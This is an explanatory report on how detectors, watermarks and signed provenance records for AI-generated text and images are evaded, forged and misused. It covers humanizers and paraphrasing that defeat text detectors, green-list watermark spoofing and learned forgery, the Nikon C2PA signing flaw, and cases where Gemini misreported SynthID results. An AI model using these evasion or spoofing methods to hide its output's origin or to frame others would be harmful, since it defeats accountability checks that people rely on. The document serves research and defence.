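All nine detectors caught fewer AI texts after paraphrasing, but Binoculars lost only six percentage points. However, AUROC rose for five of the nine, including Binoculars, so a researcher who reported only AUROC would have concluded that paraphrasing improved that detector. The paraphrasing program leaves its own signature, which makes the AI texts score more alike and, on average, further from untouched human writing, but fewer of them reach the very high scores that a strict threshold requires.

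The last column shows how much the result depends on what a detector measures. Changing individual words badly weakens detectors that score predictability, but has less effect on the trained classifiers, which rely more on style. However, the classifiers caught much less to begin with, and even after the edits Binoculars caught more than either of them. Some of the invisible changes tested, to characters and spacing, were also very damaging, but cleaning up the text before scoring it undid most of the damage.

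*PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) tested four dedicated detectors and seven general language models prompted to act as detectors on text that an AI model had paraphrased up to three times. RADAR did best. When it had to pick the AI item from a pair, repeated paraphrasing barely changed its AUROC, which was 0.910 for plain AI text and 0.909 after three paraphrases.

RADAR detected little AI text even before paraphrasing, which makes its apparent, almost complete resistance less meaningful. On single items at a 1% false positive rate, it caught only about 6% of the AI text, whether paraphrased or not. Most of the other detectors were close to chance even on unparaphrased AI text. The items are about a sentence long, which gives any detector little text to analyze.

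RADAR did much worse when it had to tell whether a paraphrased text was originally written by a human or an AI. Its AUROC was 0.748 on pairs and about 0.63 on single items. An AI model had produced the final wording of both kinds of text, so the detector had to find traces of an earlier draft. A detector that recognizes AI wording may therefore still be unable to distinguish a student's own essay polished by AI from a chatbot's essay polished by AI.

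### Tools built for evasion

Humanizers rewrite AI text to beat detectors, and they hurt detection more than ordinary paraphrasing programs, which try to reword a text while keeping its meaning. In a comparison first published in 2025, Shportko and Verbitsky put 201 AI texts through a commercial humanizer and mixed them with 201 human texts. They report results as F1 scores, which combine the share of AI texts a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right. A perfect score is 1.

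| Method | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.750 | 0.553 |
| RoBERTa | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Five simple text features | 0.721 | 0.668 |
| All three combined | 0.806 | 0.672 |

They conclude that the best detectors are the least resilient, and Binoculars did decline the most. They also say RoBERTa barely degraded, but in their figures its score fell by 0.099, nearly twice the drop for the simple text features.

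The "after" scores are worse than they look, because a program that flagged every text in an evenly split collection would catch all the AI texts and be right half the time, for an F1 of 0.667. If Shportko and Verbitsky calculated F1 in the usual way, treating AI text as the target, their best combination barely beat that score. The test was small and covered one humanizer, so it doesn't show how detectors perform against humanizers in general. But *Attacking Only Half the Data* cites a 2026 system, trained to evade detection, that cut average detection to 0.1% at a 1% false positive rate.

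The evidence for defenses is mixed. *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2025) describes a model that tries to recover the original wording before the detector scores it. This improved AUROC by an average of 22% across seven detectors. *Attacking Only Half the Data* reports the opposite result in its own test of such a defense.

A single score at a single level of difficulty can also hide how a detector fails. *Beyond Easy Wins* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025) introduces a benchmark called SHIELD to address this. It uses 87,500 human documents from before 2021, in seven styles ranging from product reviews to scientific abstracts. Seven small open models each rewrote every document, producing 612,500 AI versions. The researchers then made the AI wording more humanlike in graded steps, which undermined both the accuracy and the stability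 of leading zero-shot detectors.

SHIELD's scoring system makes two changes to AUROC. First, it gives half of the total weight to thresholds with a false positive rate below 5%, a region that makes up a twentieth of ordinary AUROC. Second, it multiplies the result by a stability score, which falls to 0.5 if the false positive rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between conditions, so a detector that scores 0.8 for accuracy would end up with 0.4.

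The stability score is a sensible addition, because a school has to choose a threshold before it knows which chatbot its students will use. But Ayoobi and colleagues calculate it from the best threshold for each condition, which a school could not know. *Attacking Only Half the Data* sets one threshold in advance and keeps it, which is a more direct test.

### Images and the Meta test

Young and colleagues estimate that detection is about 95% accurate when the generators are known and there is no adversary, but they say ready-made tools score below 70% on difficult benchmarks with leading generators. The lower figure is for precision (the share of flagged images that AI really made) rather than accuracy, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

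As with flagged essays, precision depends on the base rate. A detector that correctly classifies 95% of AI images and 95% of real ones has a precision of only 68% if one image in ten is AI-generated. On an evenly split benchmark, its precision would be 95%, so a score below 70% would show that the ready-made tools were much worse than this detector.

A detector's accuracy can also fall without any attempt to deceive it. *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images* (Vyas and Davis, 2026) describes a Reuters test of a tool that Meta previewed in July 2026. The tool identified all 40 images that Reuters made with Meta's generator, Muse Image, but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size.

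Meta's tool looks for a watermark called Content Seal and does not judge the picture itself, so the test provides no evidence about content detectors. But it does show that cropping an image can produce the same result as an attack. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, describes cropping as one of the most common image edits. Meta's website said the tool could identify cropped images. When Reuters asked about the results, the company replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may remove the watermark.

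Forty pictures is a small sample, so the true miss rate for crops like these could plausibly be from 40% to 70%. The crops were also large, and Reuters gives no figures for smaller ones.

### Most users may not try to evade

Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Reuters that catching even 90% of cases would be much better than catching none. That is a fair defense of imperfect detectors if most people who use AI don't try to hide it, and many probably don't. If the detector's verdicts at NeurIPS were mostly right, many authors there either hadn't disguised their use of AI or had disguised it badly. But nobody can count the people who evade a detector, because their work looks like everyone else's.

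How many AI essays a detector catches depends heavily on how many students disguise them. Suppose a detector catches 90% of plain AI essays and 10% of disguised ones. If 20 out of 100 students who use AI disguise their essays, the detector catches 74 of the 100. Most of the 26 it misses (18) disguised their essays. If half of the students disguise their essays, the detector catches only 50.

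## Forgery: false material that carries a genuine mark or signature

Forgery means getting a verifier to support a false claim about something's origin or history. With watermarks, researchers usually call it spoofing. Unlike a student who disguises an AI essay to avoid detection, a forger wants the verifier to find a mark or signature. The verifier can work exactly as designed, since the watermark really is in the text or the signature really does match a trusted key, but people then draw a false conclusion from the correct result.

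What a forger gains depends on what the mark stands for. A text watermark links a passage to one company's model, so a forger can use it to blame that company for hate speech or dangerous advice. A signed record can state that a camera took a picture, so a forged one can make an AI image pass for a photograph. (An AI watermark forged onto a real photograph does the opposite, and amounts to a false accusation.)

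### How a green-list watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced a text watermark that has since become a standard target for forgery research. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it scores every token in its vocabulary. The watermarking software uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which sorts the vocabulary into a new green list and red list each time. The software then raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount before the model picks a token. In one setting the researchers tested, this multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about seven.

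The boost affects the output only where several tokens are plausible. After "Barack", the token "Obama" is so likely that the model picks it whichever list it is on. Computer code and famous quotations are similarly predictable, so they carry little of the mark.

The detector doesn't need the language model. It rebuilds the lists from the text, counts the green tokens and compares the count with chance:

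z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Someone who writes without knowing the lists should use about γT green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation of that count, so z is how many standard deviations G is above γT. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z is above 4, which unmarked text should reach about three times in 100,000. Repeated phrases can raise z for human text, so they recommend counting each phrase only once. With half the vocabulary on the green list, their marked passages of 200 tokens contained about 160 green ones on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages.

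### What happens when someone changes ten words

A marked passage of 200 tokens, with γ = 0.5, might contain 150 green tokens. The number expected by chance is 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. So z is 50/7.1, which is also about 7.1.

Suppose someone changes ten separate words, each one token long. Each change can turn two tokens red, the new word and the one after it, because the new word also sets the lists for the next. Even if all 20 of these tokens were green before and are red now, 130 green tokens remain and z is 4.2, so the passage still counts as watermarked.

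Changing ten words is enough to reverse a passage's meaning. An attacker could change "safe" to "unsafe" and "never" to "always" in a chatbot's answer about a medicine, and the detector would still link the answer to the company's model.

A score of 4.2 is also the worst result the forger could get. Someone who doesn't know the lists will get green tokens half the time by chance, so the number of green tokens among the 20 affected would fall from about 15 to about 10, and z would fall only to 6.4. On average, lowering the score to 4.2 would take 40 changed words, a fifth of the passage.

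*Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, a 2024 paper, discusses where to draw the line between edited and forged text. If 190 words of a 200-word text came from the model, the detector correctly attributes most of the text to the model, but it would be a mistake to assume that the model also wrote the ten words that matter. According to the paper, a forger who edits a model's text also depends on the model for most of it, which limits what the forger can make the text say.

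### Why a robust mark helps forgers

Kirchenbauer and colleagues presented this resistance to editing as a strength because it makes the mark hard to remove. In their example, an attacker who knows the lists changes 200 words of a 1,000-token passage that was entirely green. At least 600 green tokens survive, and the z-score is still 6.3.

*No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024) argues that a watermark's resistance to editing also makes forgery easier. The more edits a mark survives, the more toxic words an attacker can insert into marked text before the mark disappears. This attack takes a single query to the model, while earlier methods usually needed millions of marked tokens to work out the watermark's pattern.

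*Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example text praising an award winner called K.G. The edited version calls her a "troublemaker" instead of a "problem-solver" and describes her character as "questionable", yet the share of green words fell only from 95% to 85%.

They then built a mark that depends on the meaning of the whole text. A separate model converts that meaning into a green list, and the detector recomputes the list from the text it receives. A paraphrase should produce nearly the same list. If someone reverses the meaning, the list changes, and the detector no longer finds an unusually high share of green words. The table shows AUROC for telling marked news articles from unmarked ones.

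| What happened to the marked text | Green-list mark | Mark tied to meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| Paraphrase with the same meaning | 0.727 | 0.720 |
| Reversed sentiment | 0.989 | 0.347 |
| Inserted hate speech | 1.000 | 0.344 |

The green-list mark behaves the wrong way round for anyone who wants to know who is responsible for a message. A paraphrase keeps the model's message and often loses the mark, while a forgery changes the message and keeps it. The new mark survives paraphrasing about as well as the old one and mostly disappears after the two forgeries. (An AUROC below 0.5 means that the forged texts tended to score lower than unmarked ones.)

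These results are promising, but Liu and colleagues trained and tested their system on the same kinds of change, reversed sentiment and inserted hate speech. A forger might instead alter a dose, a date or a name, which can do as much harm without changing the tone. If changing the meaning removes the mark, the defense also gives people a new way to hide that a text came from an AI model.

*DualGuard* (2025) objects that dropping the mark clears the company of blame but doesn't reveal the forgery or the text's source, so it uses two marks to reveal both. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) also uses two signals, one robust and one fragile, and mixes both into every token. The idea comes from image watermarking. If the robust signal is present but the fragile one is broken, the text probably came from the model and somebody changed it afterwards.

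Using two marks, one that survives edits and one that breaks when the text is edited, seems better than using one, since no single mark can do both. But a broken mark doesn't show whether the edit corrected a typo or reversed the conclusion, so someone would still need to compare the text with the original.

### Forgers who learn the mark

A forger who learns the watermark's pattern doesn't need to start from the company's text. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether a second model could learn a watermark by training on marked text. The target was Llama 2-Chat, which is trained to refuse harmful requests, with a green-list watermark. The forger's model was Alpaca, which has much weaker safeguards.

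On a set of toxic questions, the real Llama gave no harmful answers. The trained Alpaca gave harmful answers 71% of the time, and many of them carried Llama's mark. Their median p-value was 0.002, so only about one unmarked text in 500 would score as high as the median answer.

A p-value of 0.002 corresponds to a z of about 2.9, so a company that used the strict threshold of 4 would avoid most of these false attributions. More than half of the harmful answers would pass a threshold set for 1% false positives. The answers were also long, with a median of 593 tokens. In 200-token passages taken from them, the median p-value was 0.04, which is weak evidence of a watermark.

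Gu and colleagues also found that some marks are much harder to learn than others. In a separate experiment, they trained one copy of Llama 2 on 640,000 marked samples from another. How well it learned the mark depended on how many previous tokens set the green list.

| Previous tokens that set the list | Median p-value, genuine mark | Median p-value, learned mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the same list every time) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
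| 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 |

The copy's mark was almost as strong as the real one when the watermark used a single fixed list, but barely present when the list depended on the two previous tokens. More training would probably help the forger. A related method, which trains on the model's token probabilities instead of its finished text, started from the same median of 0.1 and reached 0.012 after five times as many training steps.

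Using more previous tokens also makes the mark easier to erase, because each changed word affects more scores. If three previous tokens set the list, changing ten words in the 200-token passage can affect 40 scores and could lower z to 1.4. Using more tokens would do little to stop forgery by editing, since ten changes made without knowledge of the lists would leave z at about 5.7 on average.

In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two methods of learned forgery against the green-list mark, each in four settings with 100 forged texts per setting. The detector accepted 98–100% of the texts from one method and 0–1% from the other. It accepted none of the ordinary texts.

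The successful method required more access, because the attacker had to query the company's model and see the scores it gave to possible next tokens, which a company can withhold. The method also made the writing worse. When Li and colleagues counted only forgeries that an AI judge rated at least 3 for quality, the success rate fell to 47–64%. That rate is still useful to a forger, who can discard the bad ones. Two of the four settings used three previous tokens to set the list, so a longer context did not protect the mark from an attacker with this much access. Li and colleagues describe the forgery test as a small feasibility check, and they ran it only on the green-list scheme.

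Gu and colleagues conclude that nobody should use a watermark to blame a particular model, but they would still use it as evidence that some language model wrote a text. That seems right for the marks tested so far, at least when the accusation rests on the mark alone.

### The disputed claim about SynthID

Google's SynthID is the obvious target for a forger because so many people can now check for it. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that the detector will soon cover Apple's models as well. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) says the mark should remain readable after someone crops, compresses, filters or screenshots a file. That durability would also help a forged mark survive as a picture spreads.

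In 2026 a software developer claimed to have reverse-engineered Google's AI watermarking system and shown how to strip the mark from AI images or insert it into other pictures. Google says this isn't true, according to Weatherbed (2026) in The Verge. *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* answers its title question with "Kind of, but not really." A direct test would be to submit pictures with inserted marks to Google's own detector and count how many it accepts. Testing them on a detector the developer built would not be enough, because it might respond to a pattern that Google's ignores.

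Forgers can also practise on a public detector, so Young and colleagues recommend that companies add safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before making a detector public.

### How a signature vouches for a file

Anyone who knows how to rebuild the green lists can also write marked text. Gu and colleagues note that a person could even do this by hand. A company that uses this kind of mark therefore has to choose between letting others check for it independently and keeping the rule secret.

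Digital signatures avoid this problem by using two keys. The signer keeps a private key that makes signatures and publishes a public key that can only check them, so having the public key doesn't help a forger.

A camera that supports the C2PA standard uses its private key to sign the record of statements and the image's hash. It then adds a certificate from a certificate authority that identifies the key's owner, and sometimes a timestamp from a trusted service.

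A validator, the software that checks such records, can catch later changes but not statements that were false when the camera signed them. C2PA's security guidance describes an attacker who feeds false data to the camera's processor in place of what the lens saw. In a simpler example, someone photographs a high-definition television. The camera correctly signs what came through the lens, and viewers take the image for a photograph of a real event.

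### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon added signed records to its Z6 III camera with a firmware update on August 27, 2025, and confirmed a flaw eight days later. Adam Horshack, a photographer, had found that the camera would sign a picture taken by a different camera that had no signing function. He later got it to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airplane. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone*, the signed image was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen.

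The flaw was in the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several frames into one picture. The firmware signed the combined picture even when one of the frames had come from elsewhere. The signature on the pug picture was genuine, and heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out that Horshack did not have to crack the cryptography to get it.

Nikon suspended the service and then revoked every certificate it had issued, declaring them invalid. But the suspension only stopped photographers from installing new certificates. A camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service, which removed the certificate.

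Revocation didn't stop validators from accepting the forged files. PetaPixel reports that the validation software could check for revoked certificates but did not do so by default. When Horshack turned the check on, his files failed validation. Nikon could not change the default because other people maintain the tools. Horshack asked the developers of one tool, c2patool, to make the check automatic.

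The C2PA design may help explain that default. Under version 1.4 of its security guidance, validators can go on accepting a record after the signer's certificate has expired or been revoked. Checking a certificate's status is optional, and the guidance suggests doing so when the file is signed. The reason is that certificates expire, and a newspaper should still be able to verify a 2025 photograph in 2040. A trusted timestamp can show that the certificate was valid at the time of signing. Timestamps can also limit the damage from a stolen key, since the authority can reject signatures made after the theft and keep the earlier ones. They helped Nikon less because the flaw had existed since the service began, so no signatures predated it.

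The revocation therefore affected honest photographers too. Nikon warned that the credentials on their pictures could no longer serve as proof of origin, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. A validator that checked for revocation would reject their photographs along with the pug image, and one that didn't would accept both.

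None of these reports describes anyone using the flaw to deceive the public. Horshack told people about it, and Nikon responded within weeks. A forger would have kept it secret, so validators would have had no revoked certificates to look for.

### Signing on a device that its owner controls

Young and colleagues describe a similar deception that needs no flaw in a camera. In their scenario, someone attaches a new record to an AI-made picture, claiming that a camera captured it, and signs the record with a certificate stolen from somebody's device. If the owner has reported the theft and the list of trusted signers is up to date, a good validator can warn viewers. Until then, even a careful validator may display the false record as valid.

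They conclude that an ordinary offline device, such as a camera, cannot provide high-confidence provenance without secure hardware. When a company signs AI images in its own data center, its administrators control the signing software and have a reason to protect it. Personal computers lack that protection because their owners can alter the software. Special chips can stop someone from copying the private key off the machine, but they do much less to stop an unauthorized program from using the key on that machine.

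Phones are better protected. Android and iOS can detect whether someone has removed the system's built-in restrictions and report whether the signing program has been modified. Some expensive cameras also have protected chips. Young and colleagues recommend building capture devices with secure enclaves, which are parts of the hardware that the owner and other programs cannot tamper with.

Secure hardware would make stolen keys and altered software less of a problem, but it might not have prevented the Nikon forgery, because an enclave signs whatever reaches it and the false frame arrived through one of the camera's own functions. Young and colleagues acknowledge that a secure system must also account for what goes into the enclave, but even then someone could photograph a false image on a screen.

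Banning offline signing would remove many of these weaknesses, but it would also exclude people who badly need to prove that a picture is real. Someone who films an atrocity may have no internet connection or not want to use an online service. The newer C2PA rules (version 2.3) instead let a certificate show how secure the signing device was. That will help only if websites display the security level and viewers understand it. Otherwise a forger can use the least secure device on the trusted list and get the same label that a more secure device would give.

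### DigiNotar

Web browsers had this problem long before cameras did. A browser trusts many certificate authorities, and in 2011 nearly any of them could vouch for nearly any website. An attacker could therefore get a certificate for impersonating Google by breaking into an authority that Google didn't use.

In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves hundreds of false certificates bearing its genuine signature. One covered Google's websites. Attackers used it to intercept the connections of Gmail users in Iran, whose browsers mostly showed a normal, secure connection.

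DigiNotar discovered the break-in and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and didn't warn the public. The forgery was discovered weeks later, after Google's Chrome browser showed a warning to a user in Iran. Chrome also checked certificates for Google's own sites against a built-in list of the authorities allowed to issue them, and DigiNotar wasn't on the list.

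Browser makers then stopped trusting all DigiNotar certificates. Legitimate websites with genuine certificates from the company, including Dutch government services, had to replace them. DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks.

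## False accusation: genuine material that a verifier calls fake

The Dutch government's websites were genuine, but their certificates no longer helped to prove it once browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar. Genuine photographs, videos and essays can have the same problem. In a false accusation, a verifier leads people to think that genuine material is fake.

Genuine material can be labelled fake in three ways. The verifier may make a mistake, such as flagging an untouched photograph. It may correctly detect that someone used AI, but a website or reader may conclude that the whole picture is invented. Or someone may deliberately make real material look synthetic, which is called a reversal attack. A more accurate detector would make fewer mistakes, but it wouldn't stop people from misreading a correct result.

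### How a small edit can discredit a real photograph

In a scenario from Young and colleagues, an attacker makes a trivial AI edit to a real photograph, perhaps using a "fill" or "erase" feature to change a patch of pavement. The AI tool then correctly watermarks and signs the picture as modified by AI.

What viewers learn then depends on the software that reads the file. A validator that finds the signed record shows a thumbnail of the original with the edited area marked, so viewers can see that the change was trivial. One that reads only the watermark labels the picture synthetic or AI-generated. The edit takes seconds, and the attacker doesn't have to forge anything or fool a detector.

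In another version, the attacker leaves the photograph unaltered and uses an AI generator to make a similar picture. A detector correctly flags the copy as AI-generated, and the attacker presents that result as evidence against the original. Young and colleagues write that only a digital signature on the original offers trustworthy protection against such claims, but most photographs don't have one.

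Misleading labels also appear without any attacker. gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) reports that Instagram put its "AI Content" label on pictures after users removed the background with Canva, an ordinary design tool, while AI-generated pictures went unlabeled. It suggests that Instagram's system may be reading a file's metadata or traces of processing.

This problem will grow as AI editing becomes normal. Alimardani (2026), in *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic*, points out that standard photo software increasingly includes AI retouching, so more authentic pictures carry some trace of it. Suppose 1,000 pictures of a war are circulating, 100 of them fabricated with AI, and a verifier detects AI use without error. If photographers have retouched 2% of the 900 real pictures with AI, the verifier flags 118 pictures, of which 85% are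 fabricated. If they have retouched 30%, it flags 370, of which only 27% are fabricated. The verifier is equally accurate in both cases, but its flag is much weaker evidence of fabrication in the second.

### Five detectors and 15 war photographs

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how detectors treat genuine news pictures. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, took 15 authentic images of the US-Iran war from news agencies, newspapers and Google Earth. They used AI to make two edited versions of each: one with better lighting and a blurred background, and one that changed the image's meaning, for example by showing a missile hitting a ship. The table shows how many of the 15 images in each group the detectors called AI-generated.

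| Detector | Untouched | Lightly edited | Meaning changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

(NewsGuard gives Hive's last result both as nine images and as 73%, which would be 11.)

Overall, the detectors wrongly flagged the untouched images 13% of the time. Fifteen images are too few to rank the products precisely. ScamAI's true false positive rate on such pictures could plausibly be between 16% and 68%, and even a detector that flagged none of the 15 could have a true rate of about 20%. The results still show the familiar trade-off between false alarms and missed fakes, since Sightengine flagged no genuine photographs but missed ten of the 15 serious fakes.

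Whether the middle column shows errors depends on what the label means. ScamAI's co-founder told NewsGuard that its model will classify a real image as AI-manipulated if it detects an AI filter. By that definition, ScamAI was right about 14 of the lightly edited pictures. But someone who sees "AI-generated" on a photograph with improved lighting will probably conclude that the event didn't happen. AI or Not did very well on the other two groups, but its labels would have discredited 13 of the 15 lightly edited news pictures.

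These mistakes may also be more common in the pictures that people have most reason to dispute. ZeroGPT's chief executive said that compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can cause false flags, and that news images from conflict zones often have several of these qualities.

### Writers accused by text detectors

Editors now screen submissions with text detectors, which can mistake human writing for AI output. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports for NPR on writers who say that detectors falsely flagged their work, and who are left wondering what triggered the result. Some writers worry that they could lose their reputation or a job over a flag before they can prove it wrong.

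People who did use AI might also claim that a detector wrongly flagged them, so these accounts don't show how common false accusations are. But some of the accused are almost certainly innocent, because even a detector with a very low false positive rate will flag a few honest writers if editors run enough submissions through it.

The errors may also fall repeatedly on the same people. An average rate of 1% could mean every writer has a 1% risk with each piece, or that one writer in 50 has a style the detector flags half the time. Submitting elsewhere won't help such a writer if the other editors use the same detector.

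Writers have a harder time clearing their names than photographers, who may have an unedited file or a colleague who recorded the same event. A writer can show drafts and a document's revision history, but students now use autotypers to fake such histories and evade detection, which makes a real history less convincing when someone did write their own work.

### When Gemini is wrong about the watermark

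Google's SynthID should produce few false accusations, because an unmarked photograph should rarely match the hidden pattern by chance. It was still involved in several wrong or contradictory results in 2026, at least some of which came from the chatbot that reports on the watermark.

When someone asks Gemini about a picture, it checks for a watermark and uses "its own reasoning" to write a response, according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. The user therefore doesn't see the watermark detector's result directly. Chatbots are unreliable at this kind of work. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in August that several chatbots gave it misinformation about fake content, even after the charity had published articles on the same claims.

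Schenk (2026) reported the clearest chatbot error in July, in *Warning*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. He tested Gemini with an image and a video it had made and an image and a video from a phone. He opened four chats, uploaded an AI file and a real one to each, and asked about each file in turn. In every chat, Gemini repeated its first answer for the second file. It therefore reported a watermark in a real photograph and a real video, and none in an AI image and an AI video.

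Colleagues found the same pattern with other files. A watermark cannot appear or disappear because of an earlier upload, so the fault almost certainly lay in how Gemini retrieved or reported the results. Google said on July 16 that it had fixed the problem, and Lead Stories' tests appeared to confirm this.

A case from January is harder to explain. The White House had posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest, less than an hour after Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) reports three attempts to check the White House picture with Gemini:

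- Gemini first said that SynthID had found signs of Google AI in the picture and in a cropped copy. It identified Noem's version as the apparent original.
- In the second test, Gemini didn't mention SynthID and called the White House picture an authentic photograph.
- In the third, it said that a SynthID check showed the picture was not made with Google AI.

The second answer cleared a fake, since the White House didn't dispute that somebody had doctored the picture. That answer looks like a chatbot error, because Gemini also described Levy Armstrong as stoic, which fits Noem's version. The first and third answers both cite SynthID but contradict each other, so Gemini either reported a mark that wasn't there in the first test or missed one in the third. Google could not reproduce the first result and never explained the difference. The fault Schenk found doesn't easily explain it, because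 Gemini's first answer distinguished between the files.

In October, an investigation by Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the tool. The denials don't prove the tool wrong, because photo apps may apply AI touch-ups without the user realizing it, as Young and colleagues note. At the 0.1% false positive rate that Gowal and colleagues used in testing SynthID, someone would have to check about 5,000 genuine images to get five false flags. If Google's public tool has a similar rate, any false flags here probably had a shared cause, such as a type of edit or a file format that the tool handled badly, rather than occurring by chance.

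Outsiders can now investigate such cases more easily than The Intercept could in January, because Google has opened its separate SynthID Detector website to the public. A journalist can check a file both there and in Gemini. If only Gemini gives the wrong answer, the chatbot is probably at fault. If both flag a photograph that the journalist took and never edited, the problem is more likely in the watermark detector.

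### The same watermark on a hoax and on a real event

SynthID also had a success in July 2026, when an image of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread on Reddit and X. McConnell really had gone to hospital in June and had rarely appeared in public since. Snopes, a fact-checking site, found the SynthID watermark and confirmed that the image was AI-generated. TNW's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026) reports that the watermark survived in screenshots of the image. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) calls this an unusual real-world demonstration of the technology. It wasn't the first, since The Intercept had already mentioned that SynthID exposed a fake picture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro's arrest.

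However, the watermark could not have distinguished the McConnell hoax from a real hospital photograph that somebody had sharpened with AI.

The news agency AFP (2026) investigated one such picture in March. It showed a pilot who seemed to have only four fingers on each hand, and detection tools found a SynthID mark. But a video of the same scene had been circulating since March 2, and satellite imagery confirmed the location. The scene also matched reports that Kuwait had mistakenly shot down three US warplanes that day. AFP then found an earlier copy on Telegram, blurry but otherwise identical, which verification tools classified as real. Somebody had apparently used Google's AI to sharpen a genuine photograph, and the AI had invented the missing detail.

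SynthID was correct both times. A website that put the same "AI" label on both pictures would have exposed a hoax in one case and discredited a real event in the other.

### People who set out to discredit real pictures

Some people use verification results to attack genuine evidence, and many of the documented cases concern Iran. After the government's violent crackdown on protesters in January 2026, an image of hundreds of bodies in a Tehran morgue spread widely and turned out to be AI-generated. France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre of protesters* (2026) reports that government supporters then used that image to cast doubt on a real photograph of a woman mourning at the same morgue. France 24 confirmed that the photograph was real by matching a wall and a building in it to videos and a satellite image.

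This resembles the synthetic copy in Young and colleagues' account, because a correct finding about a fake was used to argue against something real. But the government's supporters may only have exploited a fake that someone else made for other reasons.

*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes a case from Gaza that looks more deliberate. In April 2024, unknown people used AI to add a third leg to a real photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital. The altered picture circulated as supposed proof that images of Palestinian victims are AI-generated, and it kept circulating after an investigator traced the original. The extra leg was obvious, so nobody needed a detector to make the accusation.

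Others have used the output of a real detector. In 2026, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a café to counter rumors that an Iranian missile had killed him. Users ran it through Hive, which rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and they claimed this proved he was dead. Blachez and colleagues report that comparisons with other images of the café confirmed the video was authentic. They think a filter or light edit had slightly blurred the background, causing the high rating.

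A chatbot's answer can also support a false accusation. MediaConnect's *Canadian broadcaster did not publish AI-generated image after Khamenei’s death* (2026) describes a screenshot in which Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, labeled a photograph of two crying women AI-generated. The screenshot spread across several platforms as an accusation against the CBC, which had published the photograph.

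An accuser can also invent the technical evidence. In March 2026, *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) examined a claim that Erfan Kouchari's photographs of a strike in Tehran were "very likely all AI-generated". The accuser had posted answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, along with colored heatmaps, which forensic tools use to mark suspicious areas. Two experts said the heatmaps did not look like real forensic output, and one believed AI had generated them. Kouchari published his unedited pictures in reply. A second photographer had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position.

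An X account calling itself a research institute accused The New York Times of publishing a fabricated photograph of a crowd in Tehran. The account used Error Level Analysis, a real technique that looks for differences in how parts of a picture respond to compression. But it analyzed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the surrounding buttons and text, and a screenshot adds its own compression effects. Its thread received more than 600,000 views.

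Neither accusation required an attack on a working verifier. The accusers borrowed the authority that people give to forensic tools, and colored pictures that looked like analysis were enough. That is much cheaper than finding a way to fool a real detector. (Politicians can also call evidence fake without offering any analysis, which is a separate problem.)

### Why errors help people who want to deceive

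Most of the wrong results in 2026 look like honest errors or correct signals that people misread, and the clearest evidence of intent is in how people used them. None of these reports documents every step of the small-edit attack, in which someone retouches a real photograph with AI so that the resulting label discredits it. But such an attack would be hard to recognize, because a picture like the sharpened one from Kuwait would look the same whether someone wanted to make it clearer or make it seem false.

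A deceiver doesn't need that attack, because detectors already make enough mistakes to exploit. A detector with a 1% false positive rate is rarely wrong about a genuine picture chosen at random, but a deceiver can test 1,000 genuine pictures of a war and use the ones it wrongly flags, which would be about ten.

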